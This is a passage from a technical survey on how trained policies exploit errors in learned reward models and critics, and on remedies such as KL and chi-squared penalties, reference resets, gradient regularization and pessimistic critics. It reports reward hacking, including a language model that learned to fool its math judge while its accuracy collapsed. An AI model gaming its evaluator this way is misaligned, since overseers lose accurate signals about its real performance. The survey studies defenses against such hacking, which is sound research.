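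Clark and colleagues then tried to reward diversity directly, which is closer to an entropy bonus. They paired images from the same training batch and added a term for how much each pair differed. One version measured the difference in pixels, and another used a learned measure of perceptual similarity. Neither worked well. A large weight on the perceptual term made the images more varied, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them overly stylized. The diversity term is itself a score that the generator can satisfy in unwanted ways, and the perceptual version depends on another learned network.

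## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

An entropy bonus encourages a policy to spread out, no matter which outputs it spreads to. A penalty for leaving a reference model instead encourages the policy to keep producing what a pretrained model already produces. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

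where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the reference model produces output $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained policy does. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two agree and large when the policy often produces outputs that are very rare for the reference model. Training maximizes the average score minus $b$ times this divergence.

### How rarity protects against an exploit

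Collecting the terms of this objective shows what training converges to:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat Q(x)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=b\ln Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat Q(x)/b}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one, and it doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{\text{score}/b}$.

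Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a billion samples, and the evaluator scores it 3 points above everything else. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit are $10^{-9}e^{3/b}$. With $b=0.1$, the exponential is about $10^{13}$ and the exploit makes up 99.99% of the policy's outputs. With $b=0.2$, the exponential is only 3.3 million and the exploit stays near 0.3%. The two sides balance when

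$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/p)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the score advantage and $p$ the reference probability. Here that is $3/20.7\approx0.145$. The switch is abrupt, since the exploit's share rises from 1% to 99% as $b$ falls from 0.186 to 0.118.

This threshold depends on rarity only through its logarithm. An exploit with a reference probability of $10^{-18}$ has a threshold of 0.072, so a developer still needs half the penalty required for an exploit a billion times more common. Common flaws are harder to suppress. A flaw that appears in 1 in 100 reference outputs takes over at the same $b=0.145$ with a score advantage of only 0.67.

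The penalty bounds how often the policy produces the exploit but never blocks it completely. Even at $b=0.2$, the policy produces it about 3.3 million times as often as the reference model does. But the exploit then appears in only 0.3% of outputs, which barely lowers the average true reward unless each case is very harmful.

An adversarial attack's distance limit lets the attacker choose any image within it without penalty, including one that no image generator would ever produce. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* found, using an attack with no KL penalty, that leading language reward models can score gibberish above good reference answers. A KL term would penalize gibberish heavily, because an ordinary language model almost never writes it.

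The penalty also discourages good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts that asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with $b=0.04$, 27% with $b=0.01$ and 28% with no penalty. *GARDO* used a score-function method, but the optimum for a given evaluator and penalty does not depend on how training estimates the gradient.

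### When the penalty becomes a distance limit

The protection from rarity largely disappears for a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed width $s$ to a mean output. If the policy's mean lies at a distance $d$ from the reference mean, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{d^2}{2s^2}.$$

The penalty now depends only on squared Euclidean distance, like the $x^2/4$ penalty in the earlier example of a policy climbing past the best output. Suppose the evaluator's error is linear, so that moving the mean by a vector $\delta$ adds $w\cdot\delta$ to the score with no change in true reward. Training maximizes

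$$w\cdot\delta-\frac{b\,|\delta|^2}{2s^2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta=\frac{s^2}{b}\,w.$$

An attacker who can change the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$ would also move along $w$. The two solutions are the same when $r=s^2|w|/b$. Some developers adjust $b$ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target $K$. The policy then has a fixed distance limit of $s\sqrt{2K}$, which corresponds to the attacker's $r$.

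In this case, any nonzero slope in the error shifts the policy, and a larger $b$ makes the shift smaller but does not eliminate it. If the true reward also has a constant slope $v$, the optimal shift is $s^2(v+w)/b$, so raising $b$ reduces the genuine and spurious gains by the same proportion.

The number of inputs matters as much as it does for an attack. With $s=0.1$, $b=0.1$ and an error weight of 0.01 on every input, the optimal shift is 0.001 per input, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. For a robot arm with seven inputs, this shift raises the score by 0.00007. For a 512-by-512 colour image, it raises the score by 7.9 and the penalty by only 3.9. The Gaussian reference gives no protection here because it is equally wide in every direction, so a shift towards an adversarial pattern gets the same penalty as an equally long shift towards a better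 picture.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a random denoising step in an image generator as Gaussian noise around a network's predicted movement. If the fine-tuned and reference networks predict velocities $v_\theta$ and $v_0$ for a step of length $\Delta t$ with noise level $\sigma$, the KL divergence for that step is therefore $|v_\theta-v_0|^2\Delta t/(2\sigma^2)$. Clark and colleagues used a similar term in DRaFT, the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks' noise predictions. Their sampler adds no noise during denoising, so the exact KL divergence for a step would be infinite whenever the predictions differed, and the squared distance serves as a substitute.

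An image's rarity under the reference model matters again if the penalty covers the whole sequence of steps. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum for each step, which has the same form as $\pi^*$ but replaces the score with a value that includes later penalties. Multiplying these optima together gives, for a given starting noise, the reference probability of the finished image times $e^{\text{score}/b}$. To reach an image that the reference model almost never makes, the policy has to deviate from that model at many steps, and the penalties add up.

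DRaFT's penalty covers only the last of 50 denoising steps. It compares the two networks on the nearly finished image that the earlier steps produced, so it doesn't directly penalize a strange image that took shape earlier. It may still restrain the earlier steps indirectly, because all the steps share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with another preference model, PickScore, the penalty worked less well than shrinking the fine-tuned weights after training. It also required a separate training run for every value of $b$. This is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because the penalty they tested covered only one step.

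### Errors with heavy tails

An evaluator has many exploits, and the rarer ones may have larger errors. A penalty can contain them all only if the errors grow slowly enough with rarity. If the errors on the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an error exceeded once in a billion samples is about 6, and its threshold is $b=0.29$. An error exceeded with probability $10^{-18}$ is about 8.8, and its threshold is only 0.21. If instead the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, the once-in-a-billion error is 1,000, with a threshold of 48, and the $10^{-18}$ error is a million, with a threshold of about 24,000. The threshold keeps rising as the errors get rarer, so no value of $b$ is large enough for all of them.

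Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this problem into a theorem. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

This is equivalent to $\Delta$ growing faster than any multiple of $\ln(1/p)$. They proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the original is below $\varepsilon$.

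The proof raises the probability of a value above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean, while the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. With the $t^{-3}$ tail, for example, raising the probability of an error above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases the mean from 1.5 to 16.5, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is not heavy-tailed, raising the mean by 15 requires a divergence of at least 12 nats.

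Kwa and colleagues extended the result to policies that write text one token at a time. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence, while their true reward is no higher than the reference model's, though it does not necessarily collapse. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example above, 99.999% of the outputs still look like the reference model's.

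By contrast, if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed under the reference model, and the true reward has no upper limit, they proved that weakening the penalty makes the true reward as high as one likes. This is because the factor $e^{(R+e)/b}$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ splits into $e^{R/b}$ and $e^{e/b}$, so when the relevant averages are finite, the true reward has the same distribution as it would with a perfect evaluator.

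Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption, however. Exploits are often outputs with both a large error and a low true reward, such as images that lose their subject as their aesthetic score rises. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

The heavy-tailed theorem also doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. These are one of several families of high-scoring policies, and Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together. They considered the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the divergence. A policy under a cap can raise its score by making rare hacks more extreme without producing them more often. Once that score is large enough, giving up some quality lowers it less than hacking less often would. A bounded evaluator rules out the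 unlimited version of this problem because its errors can't grow forever.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by measuring the scores of two language reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normal.

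They also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method attackers use to find prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about $-1{,}340$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. By the threshold formula, any $b$ above 0.0014 would keep this sequence from dominating the policy's output. The penalty would not apply to an attacker who could submit any token sequence.

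These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models, but they cover only the scores. Measuring the errors would require the true reward. A random sample of 16,000 texts also gives almost no direct evidence about exploits with a probability of one in a billion, which a policy allowed to diverge by 20 nats could learn to produce.

### Chi-squared penalties

A different measure of divergence makes rarity count for much more. The chi-squared divergence is

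$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]-1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the example with a one-in-a-billion exploit and a score advantage of 3, moving the whole policy onto the exploit gives a KL of 20.7 nats but a chi-squared of nearly a billion. With a chi-squared penalty and $b=0.1$, the optimal policy produces the exploit about 16 times in a billion. The exploit would reach half of all outputs only if $b$ fell to about $3\times10^{-9}$. The two penalties use different units, so equal values of $b$ are not equally strict, but the chi-squared threshold falls in proportion to the exploit's probability, while the KL threshold depends only on the logarithm of that probability.

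The penalty also gives a direct limit on how much the evaluator's error can mislead training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e]\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\ \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e)}.$$

The true reward therefore improves by at least the improvement in the score minus the right-hand side. This bound requires finite variance but not independence, so it covers some heavy-tailed errors. For the $t^{-3}$ tail, whose variance is 0.75, raising the average error by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. A developer could estimate the variance by having people judge outputs from the reference model, although a sample might miss the rare outputs that contribute most to the variance.

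Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used a chi-squared divergence penalty to train language models on a fixed collection of human comparisons. The reference model writes the answers that people compare, so the data provide little information about a policy that favours very different answers. The coverage coefficient $\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_0]$, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus one, measures this problem. Methods with a KL penalty can need enough data to cover every policy that training might choose. Huang and colleagues proved that with their method, $\chi$PO, the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. The trained model performs nearly as well as the best well-covered policy and is never much worse than the reference model.

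$\chi$PO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. $\chi$PO therefore uses neither the pathwise nor the score-function gradient of an evaluator. Its guarantee assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score and that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Huang and colleagues proved that a guarantee of this kind is impossible for more general preferences, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

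Kwa and colleagues describe earlier research by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective and proposed penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each state instead.

For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, the chi-squared penalty equals $e^{d^2/s^2}-1$, which again depends only on distance, so it doesn't restore the protection that rarity provided. In the earlier image example, switching to this penalty at $b=0.1$ would cut the total shift from 0.89 to 0.12 and the gain in score from 7.9 to about 1.0, but the shift would still point along the evaluator's error. Chi-squared also suppresses rare outputs that are genuinely better, more strongly than KL does.

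### One penalty in several training methods

If training always reached the optimum, two methods with the same evaluator and penalty would give the same policy. In practice, Kang and colleagues found large differences between the policies such methods produce. Their method, SQDF (soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning), trains image generators with the pathwise gradient of a reward model and a KL penalty at every denoising step.

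Each SQDF update takes a partly denoised image $x_t$ from a store of earlier samples and runs one denoising step with fresh noise. A consistency model, which is a network that turns a noisy image into a finished one in a single jump, predicts the final image, and the reward model scores the prediction. SQDF then differentiates the score back into that one denoising step, using the loss

$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\hat Q\big(f(x_{t-1})\big)+b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big),$$

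where $f$ is the consistency model and $t$ is the number of steps left. This avoids the exploding gradients of backpropagation through the whole sequence.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 as rewards. They measured prompt alignment with preference models not used in training, and diversity with two learned measures of visual similarity. Without a penalty, DRaFT's high aesthetic scores again came with a sharp loss of diversity, and prompt alignment also fell sharply.

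They then varied $b$ for SQDF and for KL-penalized versions of DRaFT and DDPO, a score-function method for image generators. SQDF reached higher rewards while keeping better alignment and diversity, and it accounted for most of the best trade-offs. SQDF uses pathwise gradients through the same type of evaluator that had made DRaFT collapse, so the pathwise gradient doesn't by itself determine how badly training exploits a reward model.

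Part of the explanation is probably the discount $\gamma$, which Kang and colleagues set to 0.9 for the aesthetic predictor. At the first of 50 denoising steps, the score has $0.9^{49}\approx0.6\%$ of the weight it has at the last step. The penalty keeps its full weight throughout, so relative to the reward it is about 175 times as strong at the first step as at the last. Early steps determine an image's overall structure and late ones refine details, as Liu and colleagues note. SQDF thus keeps the composition close to the reference model's, while the reward mainly changes the details.

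An experiment without the discount ($\gamma=1$) supports this explanation. SQDF eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly. Without SQDF's store of earlier samples, the aesthetic score rose from 7.87 to 8.06 and one diversity measure fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Without the consistency model, the score fell to 7.10 and diversity rose to 0.62.

The two baselines applied the penalty differently. DRaFT with KL added the divergence at each step to the reward signal, with a default weight of 0.04, which Kang and colleagues chose to match the typical size of SQDF's penalty. DDPO with KL subtracted the divergence from each sample's estimated advantage without differentiating it. The exact divergence of a denoising step is the same for every image the step might produce, so if DDPO subtracts it only from that step's own advantage, it acts as a constant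 baseline and does not change the update on average.

So the sweep compares complete training procedures, and a value of $b$ in one procedure has no exact equivalent in another. The sweep also uses learned models to score alignment and diversity, so it can't rule out errors that those models share with the optimized evaluator.

### References that move

A fixed reference model eventually holds back a policy that has found something better, so some developers replace it during training with a copy of the current policy. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the replacement, the formula for $\pi^*$ applies repeatedly, and after $k$ rounds

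$$\pi_k(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{k\hat Q(x)/b}.$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with the weaker penalty $b/k$. With $b=0.3$, the one-in-a-billion exploit from the first example makes up about 0.002% of outputs after one round, 33% after two and 99.99% after three. A Gaussian policy facing a linear error moves another $s^2w/b$ every round, without limit. At the optimum, a moving reference therefore only delays exploitation. A reference that follows the policy at every update, as in Voelcker and colleagues' limit on each update of a robot's policy, likewise slows the policy without limiting how far it eventually moves.

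GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization), a method by He and colleagues, combines moving references with a selective penalty. It replaces the reference when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. It penalizes only the roughly 10% of images that the optimized evaluator ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also gives more weight to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

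The table shows results for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that training did not use. All the training runs in the table use a score-function method, and the GARDO runs use $b=0.04$.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
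| Fixed reference, $b=0.01$ | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Full GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Full GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

Without the diversity term, GARDO's results lie between those for no penalty and those for a fixed reference, as one might expect from a weaker penalty. Its HPSv3 score is better than a straight line between the two would predict, but He and colleagues changed the gating and the resets together, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, full GARDO's text accuracy kept rising while HPSv3 and diversity fell. On a second task, which tested whether images followed complex prompts, full GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, below the original model's 9.70. A fixed penalty gave a score of 10.17 but improved the trained skill much less. These declines under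 GARDO are small, but they are compatible with it having slowed exploitation without stopping it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resets more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They also used score-function training, in their case to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the larger model preferred to a reference summary.

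| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues derived the equivalence with $b/k$ and checked it on Pythia 1B. A run with $b=0.3$ and resets every 200 steps eventually reached about the same score on the optimized reward model as a run with $b=0.06$ and a fixed reference, as the formula predicts. But the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward, as judged by the larger model. No fixed value of $b$ did as well as the resets. Gradually lowering $b$ while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much.

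The resets therefore did more than weaken the penalty. Because the optimum is the same, the difference must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy's gradient shrank late in each round, after the score had levelled off, while the optimized reward model's predictions on the policy's own summaries became more accurate. They attribute this to extra training within a round, which they argue moves the policy to a flatter part of the reward model's landscape, where the next round starts.

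They argue that flat regions are more trustworthy because a true reward should change gradually. If two nearly identical answers receive very different scores, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $P$ is the probability that two samples from the policy lie within a distance $\delta$ but have scores more than $K$ apart. For $K>L\delta$, the reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds that of the true reward by at least

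$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The proof that flat maxima make such pairs rare assumes Gaussian policies and smooth evaluators, which fits continuous control better than text.

Gradient regularization drops the reference model and subtracts a multiple of $\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$ from the objective. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the policy gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference.

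On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with gradient regularization beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no regularization. The difference was larger when another language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization.

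At the top of a peak, though, the gradient is zero however sharp the peak is. With exact gradients, the highest point of $J$ is therefore also the highest point of the regularized objective, and the method can only affect which peak training reaches and how fast. Gradients estimated from small batches are never exactly zero and may be noisier on sharp peaks, so in practice the method may also make a policy less likely to stay on one.

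The evaluator's broad errors are harder to address, because on a straight slope, if the output responds linearly to the weights, the gradient has the same size everywhere and the regularization doesn't change the direction of training. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour maxima that are flat but wrong. They did not see this in their experiments, but those all used score-function training on language models. The method remains untested on image reward models with hundreds of thousands of inputs.

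## Critics refitted to fresh returns

Actor-critic methods can correct some of the evaluator's errors, whereas random actions and reference penalties only change how the policy uses the evaluator. The policy, called the actor in these methods, follows the critic's gradient to an action that the critic overrates. The robot takes that action and gets a lower return than the critic predicted. Refitting the critic to the new return lowers its estimate, so the next gradient points elsewhere. A fixed classifier isn't corrected this way, so an adversarial image that fools it once will fool it every time.

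### Removing false peaks one at a time

Suppose a robot has four possible actions in some state. Action A returns 5, and the critic's estimate is correct. B, C and D return 0, but the critic rates them at 12, 9 and 8. The actor always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and after each trial, refitting moves that action's estimate halfway towards the return.

| Trial | A | B | C | D | Action tried | Return |
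|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 8 | B | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 8 | C | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | D | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | A | 5 |

The actor settles on A at the fifth trial. The critic still overrates the other three actions, but no longer by enough for the actor to choose them, so refitting has blocked all three exploits. This took few trials because each one halves an error, so a false peak twice as high would need only one more trial.

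The loop is much worse at correcting underestimates. If the critic had rated A at −1, the actor would keep returning to B, C and D as their estimates fell towards zero, and only random exploration would lead it to try A. Otherwise, the robot would be stuck with worthless actions, even though no exploit remained.

A pathwise update also uses the critic's slope with respect to the action, but a single return only corrects the critic's value at one point. Finding the slope of a linear function of $n$ numbers generally takes its values at $n+1$ points, which means eight actions for a robot arm with seven inputs and 786,433 images for an evaluator of 512-by-512 colour images. Exploration noise supplies some of the nearby actions (TD3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action it carries out), and a neural network can also generalize from similar states. Still, returns can correct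 a small robot's critic much more thoroughly than they could correct an evaluator of images.

### When the actor moves too far between refits

Refitting can also cycle if correcting one error creates another. Suppose the action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and the true return is $1-a^2$, which is highest at $a=0$. The critic is a straight line, and each refit gives it the correct height and slope at the actor's current action. At $a=1$, it correctly predicts a return of 0, with a slope of −2. But the same line predicts a return of 4 at $a=-1$, where the true return is also 0. If the actor moves to $a=-1$, the next refit reverses the slope and sends the actor back toward $a=1$.

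Smaller moves prevent this cycle. If the actor takes $k$ gradient steps of size 0.1 between refits, it moves from $a$ to $(1-0.2k)\,a$. With nine steps, it overshoots the best action but ends 20% closer to it each time. With ten, it swings between $a$ and $-a$ forever. With twelve, the swings grow until it bounces between −1 and 1. Developers therefore have to refit the critic before the actor leaves the region where the critic is accurate.

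In their 2018 experiments with TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues found that divergence depended on the actor in a similar way. They trained critics for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A copy of each critic supplied its training targets, and they varied how quickly the copy followed the original. The critic's estimates converged similarly at every speed when the policy was fixed, but fast-changing targets made them diverge when the policy was learning from the critic.

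TD3 therefore updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. Removing this delay lowered the average return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, a four-legged robot, but slightly raised it on two other tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues expected longer delays to reduce errors further, but they kept the delay at two so that the actor would get enough updates to learn.

### Critics that learn from their own estimates

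In the examples so far, the critic learns from complete returns. Most critics instead learn from bootstrapped targets, which add a single observed reward to the critic's own estimate of the rewards that follow.

Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to a state where the critic rates the actor's next action at 12, although that action is worthless. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target for the first action is 11.88. Each time the robot takes the first action, refitting pulls the critic's estimate for it toward this false value. The critic has to correct its estimate for the second action before it can correct the one for the first.

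Small errors can also add up over many steps. If refitting leaves a difference $\delta_i$ between the target and the estimate at step $i$, then the critic's estimate is

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate that is 0.1 above its target at every step ends up 10 above the true return.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the benefit of collecting data with the current policy, which tends to visit the places where its evaluator is wrong. The paper shows that Q-learning with bootstrapped targets does not necessarily get this benefit, and that the policy and the data it collects can interact in ways that make learning unstable. Its method reweights stored transitions to approximate a better distribution of data, which substantially improved learning on several difficult kinds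 of task, including ones with noisy rewards.

### Training without enough fresh data

In offline training, the critic learns from a fixed dataset and the robot never carries out the actor's choices, so fresh returns never correct the critic. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) tested DDPG under these conditions on Hopper.

In the most informative test, two DDPG agents trained simultaneously on identical data. One agent chose the actions that produced the data, and the other only learned from the results. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's remained stable. Since the algorithm and data were the same, the likely cause is that only the first agent acted on its mistaken estimates, which produced data that could correct them.

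DDPG also failed when trained on a million transitions from an expert, because it soon moved to actions that the expert had not taken and that the critic overrated. It failed again on more varied data, recorded with large random noise in the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the same overestimates can be useful when the robot keeps collecting data, since they lead it to try uncertain actions, and the results then correct the critic.

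Their solution, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data. A second network, trained with the critic's pathwise gradient, adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. Like an attacker, the actor can move only a limited distance, but here the limit keeps its actions near the data the critic was trained on. On every task, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. One task used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time.

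Even when a robot keeps collecting data, developers often update the networks many times per new sample so that they need fewer samples. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random samples on a simple finger-spinning task, then ran up to 100,000 SAC updates without any new data. The critic's estimates grew enormously, even for state-action pairs in the data. When data collection resumed, the agents could still learn, but those given more updates took longer to recover.

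SAC already uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, but this did not prevent the divergence. When Hussing and colleagues then forced the actor to stay near the recorded actions during the updates, the divergence became much smaller but did not disappear. The actor therefore seems to trigger most of it by moving to unfamiliar actions, while the optimizer also contributes. Hussing and colleagues suspect the optimizer's momentum, which keeps pushing the estimates upwards after the first large errors.

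Their remedy divides the critic's internal features by their length before the last layer, so that only this layer sets the scale of the estimates. It does not constrain the actor. This stopped the divergence, and after 100,000 updates on the same data, agents began learning immediately. The remedy does not guarantee correct estimates for new actions, since a critic can have a false peak even when its estimates do not diverge.

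Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured those remaining errors directly in *MAD-TD*. They trained TD3 on a simulated dog and set aside 5% of the recorded transitions. At regular intervals, they returned the simulator to the states in those transitions and tried the current policy's actions there. The critic was considerably less accurate on these actions than on the recorded ones, even though its training targets relied on its estimates for them. It overestimated more with 8 or 16 updates per sample than with one.

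MAD-TD describes the actor's training as a "quasi adversarial search" for overrated actions. The "quasi" refers to the missing distance limit. The paper's method, also called MAD-TD, replaces 5% of each training batch with predictions from a learned model of the environment. The model predicts the reward and next state for the action the current policy would take in a recorded state, so the critic can learn about that action without the agent trying it.

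This small change closed the gap between the recorded actions and the policy's own. The early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, more updates per sample had often harmed performance, but now they improved it or left it unchanged. When the model predicted the results of random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level without any model data. The critic evidently needed corrections for the actions that the actor had come to prefer.

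Voelcker and colleagues also ran a projected gradient attack on the critic, starting from the policy's action on three humanoid tasks and searching for a small change to it that would alter the estimated value. The attack produced larger changes in value for critics trained without model data, either throughout training or in the middle of it. Corrections at the actor's own actions therefore made the critic smoother around them. The attack still altered the estimates of both kinds of critic, so MAD-TD reduces this weakness without eliminating it. The corrections are also limited by the quality of the learned model, and shrinking that model steadily reduced performance.

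### Pessimistic critics

Developers can also lower the critic's estimates. TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate in the targets for both. If their errors were independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smaller estimate would be about $0.56\sigma$ too low on average. This offsets some of the overestimation caused by the actor's search. But the two critics learn from the same data and the same targets, so they can share a false peak that taking the smaller estimate does not remove.

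Fujimoto and colleagues also tried using the slowly updated copy of a single critic for the second value estimate. The copy was too similar to the original and left about as much overestimation as DDPG. Two separately trained critics reduced overestimation much more. Removing the second critic from TD3 lowered the return by 44% on Hopper and 43% on Walker2d, in addition to the steep drop on Ant, but raised it by 3% on HalfCheetah.

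Like target policy smoothing, the second critic mainly limits how much of an error spreads to other states through the targets. TD3 updates its actor using the first critic alone, so the robot still has to try an overrated action to correct that action's estimated value.

Too much pessimism can stop an agent from trying good actions. On the hopper-hop task, Hussing and colleagues found that an agent with their normalized features got stuck with two critics but not with one. On some other tasks, a single critic made learning unstable.

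Recent methods try to set the amount of pessimism more carefully. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CWAC, whose critics predict both a value and its uncertainty $\sigma$. CWAC subtracts a random penalty, about $0.7\sigma$ on average at the default setting, from the value in both the critic's targets and the actor's updates. On six robot tasks, its average return was 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. Its value estimates also fluctuated less.

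On a second set of 12 tasks, CWAC had the highest return on eight. But on walker-run it scored 547, while a method with deliberately greedier value updates scored 761. Gao and colleagues illustrate the danger of excessive pessimism with two actions whose true returns are 1 and 2. Their penalty of 0.5 lowers the better action's estimate from 2.1 to 1.6, which is still above the other action's 1.0, so contrary to their conclusion, the preference does not reverse. A reversal would require a penalty above 1.1.

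CWAC also gives uncertain samples less weight when it refits the critic. A sample with twice the average uncertainty counts a quarter as much. This could slow the correction loop, because the critic is probably uncertain about actions the robot has just tried for the first time. But performance on Walker2d dropped when Gao and colleagues removed this weighting, so protection from noisy targets seems to have mattered more there.

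*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the degree of pessimism during training. It trains several critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average estimate, learning one multiple for the targets and another for the actor. The targets' multiple quickly became negative, while the actor's stayed near zero or became positive. This combination suits the correction loop because an optimistic actor leads the robot to try uncertain actions, while pessimistic targets keep untested estimates from spreading. The method outperformed REDQ, a strong method that also uses many critics, on most of 14 tasks.

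### REPPO: fresh data and small policy updates

Voelcker and colleagues' REPPO (relative entropy pathwise policy optimization) trains the critic only on data from the current policy and limits how far the actor can move before new data arrive. It does not use deliberate pessimism.

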